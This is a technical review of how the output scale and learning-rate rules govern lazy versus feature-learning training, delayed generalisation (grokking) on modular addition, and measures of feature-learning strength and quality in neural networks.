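In a very rich network, the weights have to grow before the output can change much. Each early step changes a weight by about η/γ, so after T steps the change is noticeable only if η is at least about γ/T.

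On the rich side, the lower limit therefore rises in proportion to γ and the upper limit only as γ^(2/L). With more than two weight matrices the lower limit rises faster, and the two meet at

γ = T^(L/(L−2)).

No learning rate works beyond that point, because any rate high enough for training to finish in time is too high for it to be stable. Atanasov and colleagues call the usable region the triangle of optimizability. Ignoring constants, a run of 1,000 steps can train a network with four weight matrices up to γ = 1,000,000 and one with ten up to about 5,600. With two weight matrices, the lower and upper limits on the learning rate never cross, if we also ignore a logarithmic factor.

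Their fully connected networks behaved this way after 1,000 steps on the digits task. Only networks with two weight matrices could be trained at arbitrarily large γ, and the triangle shrank with each added layer. Reducing the batch size from 256 to 16 also shrank it, because the noisier steps lowered the largest usable learning rate for very rich networks. Batch size made almost no difference for lazy networks.

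The lower limit comes with a characteristic loss curve, a long flat stretch followed by a sudden drop. In the four-weight model at γ = 100, the output has covered only 2.5% of the distance to the target after ten steps, although each weight has grown by 37% and the kernel is 6.6 times its initial size. After ten more steps, the output is halfway to the target.

Very rich networks trained on image data showed the same plateau and drop in the loss, and sometimes several drops in a row. The loss of a vision transformer on TinyImageNet, for example, plateaued twice more as it fell. When the team plotted the loss against ηt/γ, where t is the number of steps, the first drop came at the same value of ηt/γ for all the very rich networks.

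The networks appear to learn useful features during the plateau. The team found that the kernel of the last hidden layer matched the labels better before the loss fell, though the improvement was subtle in the convolutional network on CIFAR-5M. The result also depends on the matrix norm used to normalise the match. The match rose during the plateau under the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), but sometimes dipped under two other common norms. The evidence that the networks learn useful features during the plateau is therefore weaker than the evidence for the plateau itself.

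### Why Chizat's runs may have diverged

In Chizat and colleagues' experiments, VGG-11 diverged for every α below 1. The two scaling rules may explain why, but this is an inference that neither team tested.

Dividing the loss by α² makes the effective learning rate grow as γ² at a fixed width, which suits only lazy networks. At α = 0.1, the effective rate is 100 times its value at α = 1. If VGG-11, which has 11 layers of weights, was already on the rich side, the stable rate rose by a factor of only 10^(2/11), or about 1.5, so the effective rate was about 65 times too high. A learning rate of 0.01 instead of 1 would have compensated.

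This reasoning has gaps because VGG-11 was trained without muP, using momentum, a decaying learning rate and repeated passes over the same data. It is also unclear where the network lay at α = 1. If it had been deep in the lazy regime, the γ² rule would have kept working for a while below α = 1. The rule failed immediately, which suggests that the standard network was close to the turning point between the two rules, or that a learning rate of 1 was already near its stable limit.

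### Accuracy at each richness

When the learning rate was adjusted to γ, the test accuracy of a convolutional network on CIFAR-5M rose with γ and then levelled off. In all the architectures, large values of γ usually matched or beat γ = 1 if training lasted long enough, though the gains became marginal beyond some point. Accuracy barely varied across three random initialisations.

After short training, however, accuracy peaked at an intermediate γ and fell for richer networks, because the richest ones were still on their plateau. The peak disappeared with longer training. A paper that compares several values of γ after the same modest number of steps may therefore report that too much feature learning hurts, when its richest networks have not finished training. The loss curves would show this, because training loss is nearly constant on the plateau.

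The long plateau also limits the practical value of the result. In the four-weight model, going from γ = 100 to γ = 10,000 takes ten times as many steps. Atanasov and colleagues describe very large γ as undesirable in practice, because a network at a moderate γ reaches a similar accuracy sooner. They advise tuning γ, since the best online performance often came from values above 1 that a search over the learning rate alone would miss.

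Lazy networks, with γ below about 0.001, all had nearly identical loss curves when the learning rate scaled as γ². This held for both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and the team believe they were the first to show a transformer reaching the lazy limit on a large dataset. The lazy networks' loss fell as a power of the number of steps, with the slope that kernel theory predicts. Rich networks had a steeper slope, but raising γ beyond a threshold did not steepen it further. Lazy networks also made almost the same predictions as each other on individual images, as did rich networks at the end of training, but lazy and rich networks disagreed substantially.

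Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, offer a possible explanation for the steeper slope. They trained networks with two hidden layers online, using the rule of Atanasov and colleagues to adjust the learning rate to the richness. Each target was a polynomial of the input that closely matches one eigenfunction of the tangent kernel. They recorded how long the loss took to fall to 0.1, measuring time as steps multiplied by the γ-independent part of the learning rate.

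| Regime | Time to learn a target with eigenvalue λ | Slowdown when λ is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy | λ⁻¹ | 100-fold |
| Rich (γ = 1) | λ^(−1/2) | 10-fold |
| Very rich | about λ^(−0.4) | 6-fold |

Natural images contain many components with small eigenvalues. In a run of fixed length, a rich network learns more of them than a lazy one. Most of the gain comes between the lazy limit and γ = 1, which is consistent with the levelling-off at large γ. The exponent for the very rich regime is the least certain of the three, and Karkada and colleagues expect it to change with other settings. The exponent of one-half held when they varied depth, width, learning rate, batch size and the input distribution.

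Two features of the design make the lazy networks perform worse than a kernel method could. A single pass through the data leaves the components with small eigenvalues mostly unlearned, so some of the lazy network's deficit comes from slow optimisation. Loss curves for different widths also agreed more closely at large γ than at small γ, so a lazy network of ordinary width is further from its infinite-width limit than a rich one. Computing an exact kernel on a subset of CIFAR-5M would have shown how much these two effects matter.

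### Fresh data against reused data

The online results conflict with several offline studies. Geiger and colleagues found that very rich networks had sharply higher test error, and Petrini and colleagues found that fully connected networks classify images better when lazy. Atanasov and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the repeated use of examples in offline training, which they argue lets overfitting build up and complicates the effects of gradient noise. They chose online training partly to avoid both problems.

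But the studies also differ in learning rate and architecture. A poorly tuned learning rate is the least likely explanation for the results of Geiger and colleagues, because their adaptive steps and stopping rule kept very rich networks from diverging or ending on a plateau. However, their small steps excluded any benefit of large ones, whereas Atanasov and colleagues trained close to the largest stable rate. When Sclocchi and colleagues added gradient noise to offline training, a fully connected network did best in the rich regime after all. Step size may therefore still explain part of the conflict.

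Architecture can't be the whole explanation either, as a comparison by type of network and type of data shows.

| | Reused training set | Fresh data at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Lazy better on images with very small steps; rich better on digits with noisy steps | Large γ usually as good as γ = 1 or better, after long training |
| Convolutional or residual | Rich usually better on CIFAR-10, within the range tested | Large γ usually as good as γ = 1 or better, after long training |

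The offline and online columns are not fully comparable, because the offline work on fully connected networks mostly compared lazy networks with rich ones, while the main online claim compares very rich networks with γ = 1. Still, feature learning does the clearest harm when fully connected networks reuse their data. Convolutional networks avoid this harm when they reuse data, and fully connected networks seem to avoid it with fresh data. The harm therefore most likely depends on the combination of architecture and data reuse. The sparse features that Petrini and colleagues blame for the lazy advantage may do harm only when the network learns them from few examples, and fresh data would correct them.

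Two later studies support the idea that reusing data does not by itself make feature learning harmful. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with a richness setting between 0 and 1. When all ten classes were available from the start, test error, averaged over five random seeds, fell steadily as richness increased. This range did not reach the very rich regime where Geiger and colleagues saw the error rise.

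*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) studies the task of deciding whether two symbols are the same. It reports that a rich fully connected network learned the task from a small number of training symbols, and that its accuracy did not depend on the input dimension. This is a favourable case for feature learning, because a network can find the task's abstract rule only by learning features.

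*Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026), a third study, tests the overfitting explanation more directly. It describes an offline sweep with a ResNet-18 on images from a generative model, using gradient descent without momentum. The output multiplier, which sets the richness, ranged from about 0.001 to 4. The best multiplier was the same whether the researchers recorded the peak accuracy over 80 epochs or stopped training at the lowest loss on held-out images. If repeated passes had made rich networks overfit late in training, early stopping should have improved their accuracy and moved the optimum towards richer settings. But early stopping can't undo features that a network learned from too few examples in its first few epochs, so the size of the dataset could still matter.

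Deciding between the explanations would require repeating Atanasov and colleagues' joint sweep of γ and learning rate on fixed sets of 10,000, 100,000 and a million CIFAR-5M images, training on each set for as many steps as in the online run. Data reuse would be responsible if the best γ rose steadily with the number of distinct images, and the architecture would be responsible if the best γ stayed low for fully connected networks at every dataset size.

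### When the data change during training

Richer training is not always better, even with fresh data at every step. Graldi and colleagues also trained their ResNets on CIFAR-10 classes split into tasks that arrived one after another. Richer networks learned each new task better but forgot the earlier ones. Average accuracy over all tasks was highest at a richness setting of about 0.1, and above that value forgetting rose steeply. The best setting was the same for networks of different widths, but it moved back towards 1 when the tasks were more similar.

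The learning rate may have contributed to the steep rise. Graldi and colleagues scaled it as the square of their richness setting, up to 1. They point out that this rule suits lazy networks and may have given their richest networks too high a rate. A separate learning-rate search at each richness would show whether the networks forget because they learn features or because their steps are too large.

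The same concern applies to language models. Atanasov and colleagues justify online training partly by noting that large models seldom see the same data twice. But their experiments used images and simple artificial targets, mostly with plain gradient descent, while language model developers normally use Adam or a similar optimiser. Under Adam, the simple model predicts no long plateau and no upper limit on γ, because the steps don't shrink with the gradient. A false peak from short training should then be less of a problem, and a sweep of γ on a language model might look quite different from one on images.

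## Delayed generalisation on modular addition: Kumar and colleagues, Singh and colleagues

Some networks seem to pass through both the lazy and rich regimes in a single run. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic. Training accuracy reached about 100% early on, while accuracy on held-out sums stayed near chance. According to *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), held-out accuracy took orders of magnitude more steps to rise than training accuracy. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

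Grokking is useful for measuring feature learning because the network, data and optimiser stay the same throughout a run. If the early fit is a kernel solution and the later improvement comes from new features, the drop in test error between the two phases measures the benefit of those features. However, it is difficult to show that the early phase is lazy.

### Grokking as a move from lazy to rich training

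In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed that generalisation is delayed because the network first fits the training set almost as its linearised version would, and only later learns features that generalise.

Modular addition shows why the first solution can be so bad. In a wide fully connected network that reads each of the two numbers from its own block of inputs, the initial tangent kernel depends only on how many numbers two sums share. It therefore treats 3 + 4 as similar to 3 + 5 but unrelated to 2 + 5, although 2 + 5 has the same answer. Two sums that share exactly one number always have different answers, so the training sums that the kernel treats as most similar to a test sum have the wrong answer for it.

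For their main analysis, Kumar and colleagues chose a problem with simpler mathematics. The network has N hidden units, and its output weights stay fixed at 1:

f(x) = (α/N) [φ(w₁·x) + … + φ(w_N·x)], with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

The inputs are Gaussian in D dimensions, and the target ½(β·x)² depends on a single direction β. Because the sum carries a factor of 1/N, their α equals 1/γ at any width. The initial tangent kernel of a wide network is

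x·x′ + ε²(x·x′)².

The kernel's eigenvalue is 1/D for linear functions of the input and 2ε²/D² for most quadratic ones. With D = 100 and ε = 1, these are 0.01 and 0.0002, so the kernel is strongly biased towards linear functions, although the target has no linear part. Ignoring constants, a kernel method needs about D² examples (10,000 here) to learn the target, while a network that learns features needs about D (100). Between these training set sizes, a lazy network fits its examples without generalising, while a feature-learning network can also generalise.

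Kumar and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent, squared loss and no weight decay. They centred the output and set the learning rate to η₀/α², the usual rule for gradient descent. Larger α lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, and small α removed the delay. At very large α the final test loss was high because the network's kernel stayed close to its initial value.

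They concluded that this kind of grokking requires three conditions:

- The initial kernel must be poorly aligned with the target. When they used eigenvectors of the kernel matrix as labels, the network generalised at once on the first eigenvector, grokked on the 70th and failed on the 100th.
- The training set must be neither too small nor too large. With 50 examples the network never generalised, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the test loss fell together with the training loss.
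- Training must start in the lazy regime.

The test loss in this model has three parts, which come from the overall size of the weights, their misalignment with β, and any linear function in the output. In a run that grokked, the test loss first rose because the network was fitting a linear function. The weights began to align with β after about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, and the loss then fell.

Reducing ε, which makes the initial kernel worse for this target, lengthened the delay but lowered the final test loss. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poor initial features force the network to learn better ones.

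Earlier explanations attributed grokking to weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights towards a simpler solution. As a counterexample, Kumar and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23, again without weight decay. The network grokked while the total size of its weights grew, and changing α lengthened or removed the delay before it generalised.

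The choice of learning rate is unlikely to explain these results. Without weight decay, a small learning rate affects only the speed of training. Doubling it halves both the time to fit the training set and the time to generalise, so a change in the ratio of these times must come from α.

### The correction under cross-entropy and AdamW

Most research on grokking in transformers uses cross-entropy loss and AdamW. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, tested the effect of output scale in that setting. They trained a one-layer transformer of width 128 on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs as training data. Each run lasted 10,000 full-batch epochs.

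Their objection starts from the gradient of the scaled network h = αf, which is

α × (derivative of the loss with respect to h) × ∇f.

With squared loss, the middle factor is αf − y, which also grows with α, so the gradient grows roughly as α². Dividing the learning rate by α² cancels this growth. In a centred network the gradient at first grows only as α, but dividing by α² still works for plain gradient descent because the tangent kernel grows as α².

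With cross-entropy loss, the middle factor can't exceed 1 in size, so the gradient grows roughly as α. AdamW then removes even this factor. Its update is

−η m/(√v + ϵ) − ηλθ,

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, λ is the weight decay and ϵ is a tiny constant. Multiplying the gradient by α multiplies both m and √v by α, and the two cancel. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) notes that this holds only while √v is much larger than ϵ, which may fail once the training loss is almost zero.

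The gradient's scale has therefore already cancelled out, so dividing η by α² to correct for it makes the steps smaller for large α and larger for small α. It also divides the weight decay by α², because common software multiplies λ by η.

The table shows this calculation for a base learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the values Singh and colleagues used. Atanasov and colleagues' analysis of Adam implies the third rule, η₀/α, for lazy networks at a fixed width.

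| Learning rate rule | α | Learning rate | Change in output per step (1 at α = 1) | Weight decay per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η₀/α² | 0.5 | 0.004 | 2 | 0.4% |
| η₀/α² | 2 | 0.00025 | 0.5 | 0.025% |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Constant | 2 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.1% |
| η₀/α | 0.5 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.2% |
| η₀/α | 2 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.05% |

### The effect of α reverses

Singh and colleagues found that larger α delayed generalisation when the learning rate was η₀/α², as Kumar and colleagues had reported. With a constant learning rate of 0.001, larger α made the network generalise sooner. In separate runs at α = 1, raising either the learning rate or the weight decay sped up generalisation, so dividing the learning rate by α² can by itself delay generalisation at large α.

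*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that cutting weight decay from 1 to 0.1 under AdamW raised the time to grok from about 13,000 steps to 98,000, and that without weight decay the network never grokked. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports that raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 in a cross-entropy network cut the time to grok from 10,100 steps to 2,300, but at 0.3 and above the weights shrank to almost nothing and accuracy stayed at chance.

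Singh and colleagues attribute the constant-rate result to the softmax temperature, a number that divides the outputs before softmax turns them into probabilities. Multiplying the outputs by α is the same as dividing the temperature by α. If the outputs for two classes differ by 1, the higher one gets a probability of 73%, and doubling α raises it to 88%. The change in probabilities affects the gradients and the point at which the training loss falls.

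The temperature explanation does not rule out laziness, because lowering the temperature is the same operation as increasing the output scale. Keeping the learning rate constant isn't a neutral test either. Singh and colleagues kept it constant because this keeps weight updates similar in size across α, at least early in training, but in a lazy network the weights should move less as α grows. At a constant rate, the network with α = 2 changes its output four times as fast as the one with α = 0.5.

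Both of their results favour the network whose output changes faster per step, which is the small-α network with a learning rate of η₀/α² and the large-α network with a constant rate. A sweep with η₀/α would remove this difference, provided that λ rose in proportion to α to keep the decay per step fixed. Dividing the time to generalise by the time to fit the training set would also help, because a large-α network could generalise sooner and still have a longer delay relative to its fitting time.

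### Which of Kumar and colleagues' results are affected

The objection does not apply to the polynomial task or to the modular addition network trained without weight decay. Both experiments used squared loss and plain gradient descent, for which the correction is appropriate on the lazy side. The modular addition result also shows that α can control grokking on that task, so the disagreement is about the training method, not the task.

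The transformer result is less certain. Kumar and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with cross-entropy loss and AdamW and found that grokking vanished at α = 0.15, but they do not report the learning rates of these runs. Singh and colleagues assume the runs followed the η₀/α² rule. If so, α also changed the step size and the weight decay.

Another experiment by Kumar and colleagues has the same problem. The transformer grokked with α = 0.5 and a weight decay of 1. Raising the decay to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α to 1.4 brought it back. They interpreted this as laziness and weight decay working against each other. But under the η₀/α² rule, raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 also divides the learning rate by about 8. The decay per step is therefore 5 times that of the first run in the second run, but only 0.64 times in the third. This reduction would bring back the delay even if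 α had no effect on laziness.

Their experiments on MNIST and on a teacher–student task copy earlier work that induced grokking with large initial weights. The teacher–student task used AdamW, so the optimiser part of the objection applies there too. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, raise a different problem with the MNIST example. That example multiplies the initial weights by a large factor, trains on 1,000 images and reaches a final test accuracy of only about 80%. The accuracy of a new linear classifier fitted to the last hidden layer fell early in training, so the features were getting worse. With ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay disappeared.

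### Whether features change before generalisation

Singh and colleagues also question the account more directly, by tracking the features just before the output layer on the training examples. They measured the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the features use, and the shape of the eigenvalue spectrum. Both changed continuously during training, and networks that generalised sooner tended to compress their features sooner. Singh and colleagues conclude that the transformer learns features throughout training and never has a purely lazy phase.

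Moving a normalisation layer also changed how long the delay lasted. The transformer generalised fastest when the inputs to its fully connected layers were normalised, and did not generalise within 10,000 epochs when only the query and key inputs to attention were normalised. The length of the delay is therefore a poor measure of laziness when comparing architectures.

Chou and colleagues found early feature changes in a wider set of tasks, including modular addition and the composition of permutations. They measured the smallest number of dimensions onto which the features can be randomly projected with at least a 50% chance that a linear rule still separates the classes. A lower number means better-organised features. Before test accuracy started to rise, this number had already gone through 20% to 80% of its total drop on training examples and 5% to 50% on test examples.

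These measurements rule out a strict version of the account, in which the features stay frozen and then suddenly start to change. They don't rule out a weaker version, because even in a network with large α the features move from the first step, only much more slowly than the output. The account requires the early network to make nearly the same predictions as its initial kernel would, and neither measurement tests this.

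Kumar and colleagues tested it on the transformer and found that its loss soon diverged from the linearised network's, a divergence they attribute to weight decay. They therefore call the move from lazy to rich training "sufficient but not necessary" for delayed feature learning. The two teams largely agree on this point.

Chou and colleagues changed several settings at once when they compared runs of a fully connected network on modular addition. The version that did not grok had a smaller output scale, a learning rate 20 times higher and 60% of the data for training instead of 50%. The comparison therefore can't show which change removed the delay, though their measurements within a single run do not depend on it.

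### Changing the kernel directly

Theoretical work supports the lazy-to-rich account in some settings. According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), Lyu and colleagues proved in 2024 that certain networks with large initial weights and small weight decay move sharply from a kernel solution to a rich one. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the complexity of lazy and feature-learning solutions on modular addition. In its experiments, which used squared loss and quadratic activations, the measured complexity tracked the onset of generalisation.

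Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain what drives the features to change once the network has fitted its training set. They consider squared loss with weight decay. Weight decay pulls the output away from the targets, so some error always remains. In a network with two weight matrices and a fixed kernel, the fraction of the target left over along a kernel eigenvector is

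2λ/(Λ + 2λ),

where Λ is the eigenvalue and λ is the weight decay, adjusted for how the loss averages over examples. If Λ is 18λ, 10% of that part of the target remains, and if Λ is 2λ, half of it does. The remaining error is therefore relatively largest where the kernel is weakest. Under further assumptions, this error makes the kernel grow along directions that matter for the task, until the network generalises.

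The theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ). Pracher and colleagues confirmed this on addition modulo 23 with a grid of 7,560 fully connected networks and with 1,890 small transformers, all trained with plain gradient descent. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, the tangent kernel kept developing periodic patterns after training accuracy had levelled off.

The delay alone is weak evidence of feature learning, because linear models with fixed features can also grok, and their delay has the same dependence on 1/(ηλ). If that dependence carries over to AdamW, the η₀/α² rule for the learning rate makes the delay grow as α². Doubling α would then quadruple the delay whether or not the network became lazier.

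Pracher and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the kernel while keeping the output scale, learning rate and weight decay fixed. They trained 40 pairs of networks on addition modulo 97. The two networks in each pair had the same initial weights and data, but for the first 3,000 steps one had an extra penalty that pulled its tangent kernel towards that of an already trained network. Both then continued with the same loss for the rest of the 30,000 steps. On average, held-out accuracy first passed 50% after about 13,500 steps with the early penalty and 20,200 without it.

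This is the best evidence among these experiments that the state of the kernel affects when a network groks. The penalty may also have changed other things about the network, and the target kernel came from a network that had already learned the task. The experiment used squared loss and gradient descent, so it does not establish what causes the delay in transformers trained with AdamW.

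## How much features change versus how much they help: Göring and colleagues

In the grokking experiments, a network's features often changed well before its test accuracy rose, so the amount of change is a poor guide to how much it helps. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) call the amount of change "feature-learning strength" and the resulting improvement in test error "feature quality". They argue that existing measures of feature learning capture only strength, and that strength does not predict generalisation. ICML lists the paper as *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*.

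### Learning curves against the tangent kernel

Göring and colleagues measure quality by the feature-learning gap, with the network's own tangent kernel as the baseline. Because the gap is a difference in error, it barely changes with further improvement once the network's error is small. If the kernel's error is 1, a network with an error of 0.01 has a gap of 0.99. Cutting the network's error another 100-fold raises the gap only to 0.9999. Learning curves show such improvements better.

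One of their tasks was a staircase function of 30 inputs, each either +1 or −1:

f(z) = z₇ + z₂z₇ + z₀z₂z₇ + z₄z₅z₇ + z₁ + z₀z₄ + z₃z₇ + z₀z₁z₂z₃z₄z₆z₇

Only 8 of the 30 inputs affect the target. One can order the terms so that each adds exactly one new input. This helps gradient descent learn the product of seven inputs, since a network that already responds to z₇ can learn z₂z₇ more easily, and the same holds for later terms. Another task was to learn a multi-index function, here a random polynomial of degree five in three hidden directions of a 20-dimensional Gaussian input. For both tasks, the team used Adam to train networks with four hidden layers of 400 ReLU units in muP.

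After about 1,000 examples, the networks beat their kernels by orders of magnitude on both functions. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet performed about as well as its kernel until the training set reached roughly 10,000 images.

Göring and colleagues define the crossover by a critical training set size, beyond which every sufficiently wide network has less than about a tenth of its kernel's error. In muP, this size did not depend on width and depended only weakly on depth and the base learning rate, although very small rates made training very slow. In the standard parameterisation it changed with width, which they attribute to poorly chosen hyperparameters. A poor choice of learning rate is therefore unlikely to explain the large gaps on the synthetic functions.

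### Why these targets defeat fixed kernels

The initial tangent kernel of a wide fully connected network treats all input directions alike, as in the teacher experiment of Chizat and colleagues. It gives z₂z₇ the same weight as any other product of two inputs, so it has to learn all such products at once. Thirty inputs have 435 products of two, 4,060 products of three and 2,035,800 products of seven.

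Seven of the eight terms in the staircase function involve at most three inputs, so a kernel should need several thousand examples to learn them, but about two million to learn the last term. Each term supplies an eighth of the target's variance, so the kernel's error should level off at around that fraction while the network's error keeps falling. This count is rough, but it explains why the gap is so large. The explanation is similar for the multi-index function, since a polynomial of degree five has 56 coefficients in three variables and 53,130 in twenty.

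Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, turned this kind of counting into a theorem. Their inputs have d dimensions, but the target depends on only d₀ of them. The informative directions have variance r² and the rest have variance 1. Kernel ridge regression then behaves as if the input had

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

dimensions. With more than about d_eff^ℓ examples but fewer than d_eff^(ℓ+1), it learns the part of the target that a polynomial of degree ℓ can express and nothing beyond that.

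The table applies this formula to the sizes in their simulations, d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Variance of the informative directions (r²) | Effective dimension | Examples for a polynomial of degree 2 | Examples for degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 10¹² |
| 8 | 128 | about 16,000 | about 270 million |
| 64 | 16 | 256 | about 66,000 |

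In the last row, the kernel does as well as it would if it were given the 16 directions that matter. A kernel therefore fails when the informative directions look like all the others, as in both of Göring and colleagues' synthetic tasks.

Ghorbani and colleagues also proved that the error of the best possible network of a given width does not depend on r. The theorem does not guarantee that training finds this network. In their simulations, trained networks with 4,096 hidden units had much lower test error than the kernel. The networks' error did rise as r fell, though more slowly than the kernel's, and the team did not explain this.

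The theory also suggests why kernels do well on images. Natural images differ mostly in their low frequencies, the broad patches of light and dark, and their labels also depend mostly on these. To test this, Ghorbani and colleagues added noise to the high frequencies of Fashion-MNIST pictures, in both the training and test sets, so that the informative directions no longer stood out. On the original pictures, a network with one hidden layer and its kernels had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the kernels' accuracy fell much faster than the network's.

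They also tried the opposite change, replacing the low frequencies with random noise of the same mean and covariance. The label then had to come from the high frequencies, where images vary little. Again the kernels lost accuracy faster than the networks, both with fully connected architectures on Fashion-MNIST and with a convolutional one on CIFAR-10. Because these experiments vary only the data, they imply that a small feature-learning gap on ordinary CIFAR-10 is partly due to how well the initial kernel suits photographs.

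In-context learning, where a trained model infers a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights, shows the same polynomial scaling. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two models, each with a single attention layer. The kernel learner passes each input through a fixed nonlinear map before attention, and the feature learner applies a learned nonlinear function after it. Each task has its own hidden direction. The kernel learner needs on the order of d^k examples in its input to learn the degree-k part of the target, while the feature learner learns all parts at once from about d examples. For d = 100 and k = 3, that is a million examples against 100, ignoring constants.

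Fixed features still had an advantage in one case, when the pool of training tasks was small and pretraining was long enough. The kernel learner could then make smaller errors on tasks it had already been trained on. The two models differ in architecture, so this comparison, unlike a sweep over the output scale, does not isolate the effect of the training regime.

### Deciding whether two symbols are the same

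*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* compares regimes more cleanly because it uses the same network at every richness. The network has one hidden layer and must decide whether two symbols, each a random vector of d numbers, are identical. It trains on pairs drawn from a fixed set of M symbols and is tested on new symbols.

Four hidden units are enough to solve the task. Two of them have weights that are the same for both symbols, and the other two have weights that are equal in size but opposite in sign. If the symbols are identical, the opposite-sign units receive exactly zero, and the output is positive. If they differ, a large negative output weight on those units makes the answer "different" very likely. Rich networks did develop weights of these two kinds. The researchers derived an approximate formula for a rich network's test accuracy,

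½ + ½Φ(√(2M(M − 1) / (13(π − 2)))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. It gives 91% for three training symbols and 97% for five, whatever the input dimension d. The derivation is heuristic, but simulations agreed closely with it.

A lazy network can't build such units, so it must rely on a weak statistical difference between the two kinds of pair. In the tangent kernel, a new "same" pair is on average more similar to the "same" pairs in the training set than to the "different" ones, by an amount of order 1/d. Over P independent training examples this signal adds up to about P/d, while random fluctuations grow as √P. The signal exceeds the fluctuations once P is greater than about d², and the number of symbols must also grow as d².

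The proof gives an upper bound on the lazy network's error, so it shows that about d² symbols are enough, but not that they are necessary. In the simulations, the number of symbols needed for high accuracy grew roughly as d², which supports the stronger claim that about that many are needed. Lazy networks often needed hundreds or thousands of symbols.

The learning rate is probably not the cause. Göring and colleagues varied γ from 0.00001 to 1 and set the learning rate proportional to γ², which is the appropriate rule for plain gradient descent in the lazy regime.

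On two artificial image tasks, judging whether two random bit patterns matched and whether two rotated shapes matched, richer networks again needed fewer training patterns. On a third task, judging whether two CIFAR-100 photographs belonged to the same class, richer networks usually did better, but the richest one did worst. The researchers suspect overfitting.

### Three measures of strength

Göring and colleagues group the existing measures of feature-learning strength into three families.

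- **Change in the tangent kernel.** This is the kernel distance that Kunin and colleagues used, 1 minus the cosine similarity of the initial and final kernel matrices, but computed after centring the matrices.
- **Number of final-layer features in use.** Decompose the kernel of the last hidden layer into eigenfunctions, ordered by eigenvalue, and count how many it takes to account for 95% of the network's output. A small number indicates strong feature learning, because the network has condensed what it needs into a few directions.
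- **Feature dimensionality.** For a feature with weight vector Wᵢ, this is ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)², where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with a direction to itself scores 1, and two features that share one direction score ½ each.

In their test, Göring and colleagues compare networks trained on true labels with networks trained on randomly shuffled ones. Shuffled labels have no pattern that carries over to new data, so a measure that predicts generalisation should give clearly different values in the two cases.

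On CIFAR-10, neither the change in the tangent kernel nor the number of features in use distinguished true from shuffled labels. The number of features in use also did not distinguish them on the staircase function. The feature dimensionality results are unusable because the paper's text and a figure caption attribute the sparse pattern to opposite conditions. Göring and colleagues do report that the output scale strongly affects feature dimensionality.

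The shuffled-label test shows that how much features change can't be used as a score for generalisation across datasets, because a network also has to change its features to memorise random labels. But most lazy-versus-rich experiments keep the dataset fixed and vary only the richness. A measure that fails the shuffled-label test could still rank networks correctly by generalisation in such a sweep.

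Göring and colleagues also measured how well the top eigenfunctions express the true target, instead of the network's own output. This variant did correlate strongly with test error on the staircase function. Computing it requires the true target, so it describes the quality of the learned features rather than the strength of feature learning. The correlation is consistent with the earlier finding that a kernel predictor using a trained network's final kernel does about as well as the network.

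### Multiplying the output by 100

On the staircase function, the change in the tangent kernel initially seemed to predict generalisation. With a few thousand examples, it rose for true labels but not for shuffled ones. When Göring and colleagues divided the network's output by 0.01, this difference disappeared, but the test error stayed largely the same. They conclude that kernel change is not a robust predictor of generalisation.

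Dividing the output by 0.01 multiplies it by 100, so in the notation used here α rises from 1 to 100 and the network should become much lazier, though whether it does depends on the optimiser and the learning rate. According to the paper's appendix, the team trained these networks with AdamW and gradient clipping, starting from weights of size about 1/√N. The appendix lists a single learning rate, 0.005, for both output scales, and no rescaling.

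Under Adam, a lazy network needs a learning rate proportional to 1/α. The table gives an example for a network with hidden layers of 400 units, whose hidden weights start at about 0.05.

| | Original output | Output × 100, same learning rate | Output × 100, rescaled learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Movement of a hidden weight in an early step, relative to its initial size | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
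| Resulting change in the output (original = 1) | 1 | 100 | 1 |

At the unchanged rate, the weights move as far per step as before, so the larger output scale does not keep the network close to its starting point. Gradient clipping does not limit this movement, because AdamW largely cancels the overall size of the gradient. The learning rate followed a cosine decay and, if it ended at zero, dropped below 0.00005 only in the last 6% of training. The formula for the scaled output also does not subtract the initial output. Without this centring, the network starts with outputs 100 times larger than usual and has to move its weights to undo them.

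The test error suggests that the scaled network was not lazy. On the staircase function, the kernel's error is orders of magnitude higher than the network's. If the tangent kernel had stayed constant, the network would have been a kernel method and its test error would have risen to the kernel's level. If the test error really stayed the same, the network must have learned useful features at the larger output scale too.

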